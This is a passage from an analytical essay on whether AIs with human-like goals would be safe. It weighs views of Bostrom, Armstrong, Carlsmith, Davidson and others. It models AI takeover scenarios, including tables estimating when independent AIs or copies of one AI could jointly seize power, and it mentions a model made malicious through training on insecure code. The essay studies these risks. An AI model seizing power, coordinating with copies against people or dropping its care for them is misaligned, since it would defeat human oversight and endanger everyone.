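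Willingness to bargain is therefore a weak reason to hope that bundling is true. AIs with very different goals could all benefit from peace, and an AI could have human-like selfishness and still benefit from war. Sympathy would matter most where bargaining stopped working. An AI that was short of energy but cared about people might leave them some electricity even though it had a better use for it. Salib and Goldstein also speculate that AIs trained on human writing could come to value having people do certain jobs for its own sake. People would then have something to sell even if machines could do everything more efficiently.

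Evidence that trade promotes peace among people would also apply better to AIs with human-like goals than to an AI whose only goal concerns prime numbers. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other. In a randomized trial, Israelis who were given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace.

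But people can also respond to mistreatment with violence. As guive points out, slave revolts have led to indiscriminate massacres of free people, and this could be a reason to give AIs rights before they have a grievance. An AI that cared only about primes would resist its owners if they got in its way but wouldn't want to punish them afterwards, whereas an AI with a human sense of fairness might.

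### The range of human motives

Bostrom observes that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill would be close neighbours in the space of all possible minds, and that their brains would look nearly identical. He uses the comparison to show how alien an AI could be. The same small region also includes the officials whose crimes Arendt wrote about, so we learn little about an AI from being told that it is "human-like".

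Armstrong makes a similar point with a list of scientists that runs from humanitarians such as Charles Darwin, through the amoral rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, to Shirō Ishii, who directed lethal experiments on prisoners in Japanese-occupied Manchuria. He also notes that many people used to enjoy torture and executions as public spectacles. These crowds are a greater problem for bundling than unusual individuals are, because the people in them had ordinary human motives, including sympathy for their families and friends, and their customs allowed them to enjoy a stranger's pain.

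Bostrom lists loyalty to one's own group among the motives we might expect in any intelligent social species. If an AI acquired that motive, it would matter a great deal whether it saw people as part of its group, since it might feel closer to other AIs.

An AI with harmless final goals could also do harm on someone else's behalf. Armstrong thinks people's instrumental goals are far more varied than their final goals. For money, people have designed weapons, organized the logistics of genocides and written emotional press releases they didn't agree with. Similarly, anyone who controlled the things a human-like AI wanted could direct its work towards almost any aim.

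Armstrong suggests that even an AI that loved humanity might agree to serve a bad cause for a day if it were promised something good enough in return. Its owner could switch it off that evening without keeping the promise, then make the same offer to a fresh copy the next morning. The owner could keep an AI working for the cause indefinitely this way, even though no copy ever wanted to advance it. Armstrong says such tricks may or may not work, depending on how the AI is set up. An AI that suspected the trick could refuse.

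One of the best reasons to want AIs with human-like goals is that they might refuse to help someone seize power. Anyone who seizes power without AI needs soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse to take part. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson worries that AI could enable one person or a small group to take over the world. AIs with a conscience might make this harder.

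However, a usurper who can train and copy AIs has an advantage over one who relies on people. If only 1% of possible versions of an AI would help, someone who tried 300 independent versions would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The usurper could then replace all the others with copies of that version, whereas a general can't replace soldiers who refuse an order with copies of one who obeys.

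### Human values and unlimited power

In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith asks whether people would be safe for one another if they had the power a superintelligence might have. One argument for AI risk holds that a powerful enough AI could make the future nearly worthless even if its goal differed only slightly from ours. Carlsmith points out that this argument isn't specific to machines. If slight differences are enough, most people might be "paperclippers" relative to one another.

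Human-like goals might not make a powerful AI safe, because moral views that agree about ordinary cases may disagree about extreme ones. A classical utilitarian wants as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while a negative utilitarian wants only to minimize suffering. The table uses invented numbers to show how each would judge four options, with changes measured relative to doing nothing.

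| Option | Change in happiness | Change in suffering | Classical utilitarian's score | Negative utilitarian's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fund a hospital | +5 | –5 | +10 | +5 |
| Fill the galaxy with mostly blissful minds | +1,000,000 | +1,000 | +999,000 | –1,000 |
| Painlessly end all life | –100 | –50 | –50 | +50 |

Both would fund the hospital, so someone who knew only their donations might think they had nearly the same values. With unlimited power, the first would fill the galaxy and the second would end all life. Carlsmith adds that even two classical utilitarians could disagree about which experience is the best form of happiness. Each might then think the other's ideal universe was mostly wasted.

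People might come to agree on values if they thought about them for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has adequately defended. Much of what people want is for themselves, their families or their communities, and two egoists who understand each other perfectly can still each want the same money for themselves.

Carlsmith thinks a great many people would do much better with the future than a paperclip maximizer would, in part because they wouldn't kill everyone. That is fair, since most disagreements about the ideal future don't give either side a reason to exterminate the other. His more important point is that we normally don't have to find out what our neighbours would do with absolute power, because we rely partly on shared moral norms, but also on laws and on other people's ability to resist.

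In a LessWrong discussion of the essay, two commenters disagreed about how much of this peace depends on kindness. One argued that most people care about others for their own sake. He thought the roughly 1% who are purely calculating toward everyone already do a lot of damage, and that life would be terrible if 90% of people were like them. The other replied that the world runs mostly on self-interest, because even a completely selfish baker would sell bread, and fraud usually isn't worth the risk of getting caught.

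Both could be largely right about ordinary life. But the selfish baker behaves well because other people can punish fraud or shop elsewhere, and an AI with absolute power would face neither threat. It would treat people well only if it cared about them. The relative peace of human societies is therefore only weak evidence that an all-powerful AI with human-like goals would be safe.

People who seize power are also unlikely to be typical. Suppose 90% of characters are considerate and 10% are ruthless, and that 0.1% of the considerate ones and 10% of the ruthless ones would seize power if they could. About 1% of all characters would then seize power, and about 92% of those would be ruthless. Forethought's essay makes this point about human usurpers, who Davidson thinks are more likely than other people to be narcissistic, manipulative and callous. He notes that a ruler whose position was completely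 secure might behave better, because they would have less to gain by mistreating people.

Davidson also points out that people sometimes cause suffering out of revenge or sadism. A paperclip maximizer might kill everyone, but it would have no reason to keep people alive in order to hurt them. Bundling could therefore make human extinction less likely but a deliberately cruel future more likely. If some futures would be worse than extinction, human-like goals may not rule out the worst outcomes.

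He leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. One of his reasons is that evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, while developers can monitor AIs closely and try to reward only good behaviour. This would make AIs better than people, which is more than bundling implies. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that several people had previously concluded that a human takeover would probably be better. There is little evidence on either side, because no AI has taken over and no human has had the technology in question.

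Dividing power among many AIs would avoid the danger of a single dictator, but Carlsmith warns that people could still fare badly if the competing AIs were all indifferent to them. He thinks good values need to be backed by enough power to protect them. The computer scientist David Duvenaud told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that problems could remain even if every AI served particular people or groups, because civilization as a whole might still move towards something nobody wanted, probably growth for its own sake. Human-like goals wouldn't necessarily prevent this, just as fishing crews can empty a sea even if they all want it to stay full.

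### Independent characters and copies

The number of different characters among the world's AIs also affects the risk. Suppose that 1% of human-like characters would seize power given the chance. Among 100 independent characters, the probability that at least one would try is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

If the 100 AIs are all copies of one character, the probability is only 1%. But if that character would try, every copy would join in.

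In both cases, the expected number of AIs that would try to seize power is one, although the copies may seem much safer. Which case is more dangerous depends on how many AIs would have to act together to succeed.

| AIs needed to seize power | Chance with 100 independent characters | Chance with 100 copies of one character |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 1% |
| 2 | 26% | 1% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 1% |
| 10 | Less than one in ten million | 1% |

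Variety in the AIs' characters would be very dangerous if a single AI could take over before anyone responded, because the worst character would decide the outcome. If a takeover needed many AIs, variety would protect people, because a lone usurper would usually face 98 or 99 others that might help stop it. If the others were copies of the usurper, they would side with it instead.

Present systems are more like the copies, since each leading company runs a huge number of instances of a few models. Instances of the same model still differ in practice because each has its own instructions and conversation, so some might refuse to join a takeover that others attempted. Salib and Goldstein nevertheless oppose giving AIs a right to copy themselves without oversight. An AI that could easily coordinate with many copies of itself might no longer have enough reason to stay at peace with people.

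Human-like selfishness could make copies of an AI less likely to unite against people. A hundred copies of a selfish AI might each want to rule and have little reason to trust one another, whereas copies of an AI devoted to a cause would all want the same result and might not care which of them achieved it.

Using copies also reduces the number of different characters only at a given time, because developers keep replacing their models and each new one may have a somewhat different character. If each new model independently had a 1% chance of being one that would seize power, the chance of at least one such model in 100 releases would again be 63%.

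### Conditions for reassurance

Bundling of goals with competence would be reassuring if the goals included care for people in every highly capable AI. That care would also have to survive further training and the AI's gaining power, and it would have to be impossible for anyone to remove deliberately.

The evidence for care is encouraging but limited. Forethought's essay describes today's models as kind, cooperative and open-minded, and guive finds Claude's moral reasoning better than that of any politician. These are mainly judgements about what models write when they have little power. The experiments on emergent misalignment showed that a language model can also adopt a malicious human-like character. A model can therefore learn care from people, and developers can encourage it, but a competent model won't necessarily have it.

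There is much less reason to think that every highly capable AI would care about people, because the link between AI and human motives may weaken as AIs learn more by trial and error and less from human writing. A single AI that didn't care could cause a catastrophe unless other AIs or people could stop it. Requiring every such AI to care about people is therefore the most demanding condition if taken literally, but in practice it might be enough for caring AIs to be common and powerful.

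Nobody can safely test whether an AI would still care about people if it had absolute power, because the test would involve giving it that power. The record of human rulers is discouraging, but it has two possible explanations. Ruthless people may be more likely to gain power, or power may make people ruthless. In the first case, developers might avoid the problem by choosing a character with no desire to rule. In the second, even a carefully chosen character could become dangerous. An AI might also lack whatever power corrupts in people, but then we would be relying on it being different from us.

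We can study the danger from further training more directly. Bostrom warns that copying or enhancement could corrupt inherited motives, so even an AI copied from a kind person might not stay kind. He also observes that people often seem content to let their final goals drift. If AIs were like us in this way, a kind AI might guard its values less carefully than a paperclip maximizer would. Bostrom also mentions a more hopeful possibility, an agent that wants to be motivated by compassion.

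Davidson expects future AIs to spend much more of their training on automated tasks, such as programming and AI research. In Forethought's essay, he says such training might instil a desire to make progress every minute and an aversion to anything not strictly necessary for the task. An AI that works as a counsellor may get a lot of training in kindness, while one that manages factories may get little, yet might well control more of the physical world.

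Anthropic's finding that good behaviour persisted through later training gives some reason for optimism. However, that later training was itself meant to make the models harmless, so a long period of training that rewarded only productivity would be a better test of Davidson's worry. To reduce the danger, he suggests training an AI programmer inside a simulated company, where it has to deal with colleagues and customers and is sometimes rewarded for how it treats them.

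The least plausible condition is that nobody could remove the care on purpose. Armstrong imagines starting with an AI like a charity worker who is obsessed with saving lives in poor countries but doesn't want to meet the people she saves. Designers might then replace "saving lives" with "maximizing the number of paperclips" and keep the AI's dedication. He admits this is speculative. But researchers have already made a helpful model malicious by training it on insecure code, and someone who wanted a callous AI could try much more direct methods.

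Railton suggests that ethical sensitivity and general competence develop together, which gives some reason to expect that removing one would damage the other. This would protect people only if the damage were severe, because an AI that lost its ethical sensitivity and a tenth of its competence could still be very dangerous.
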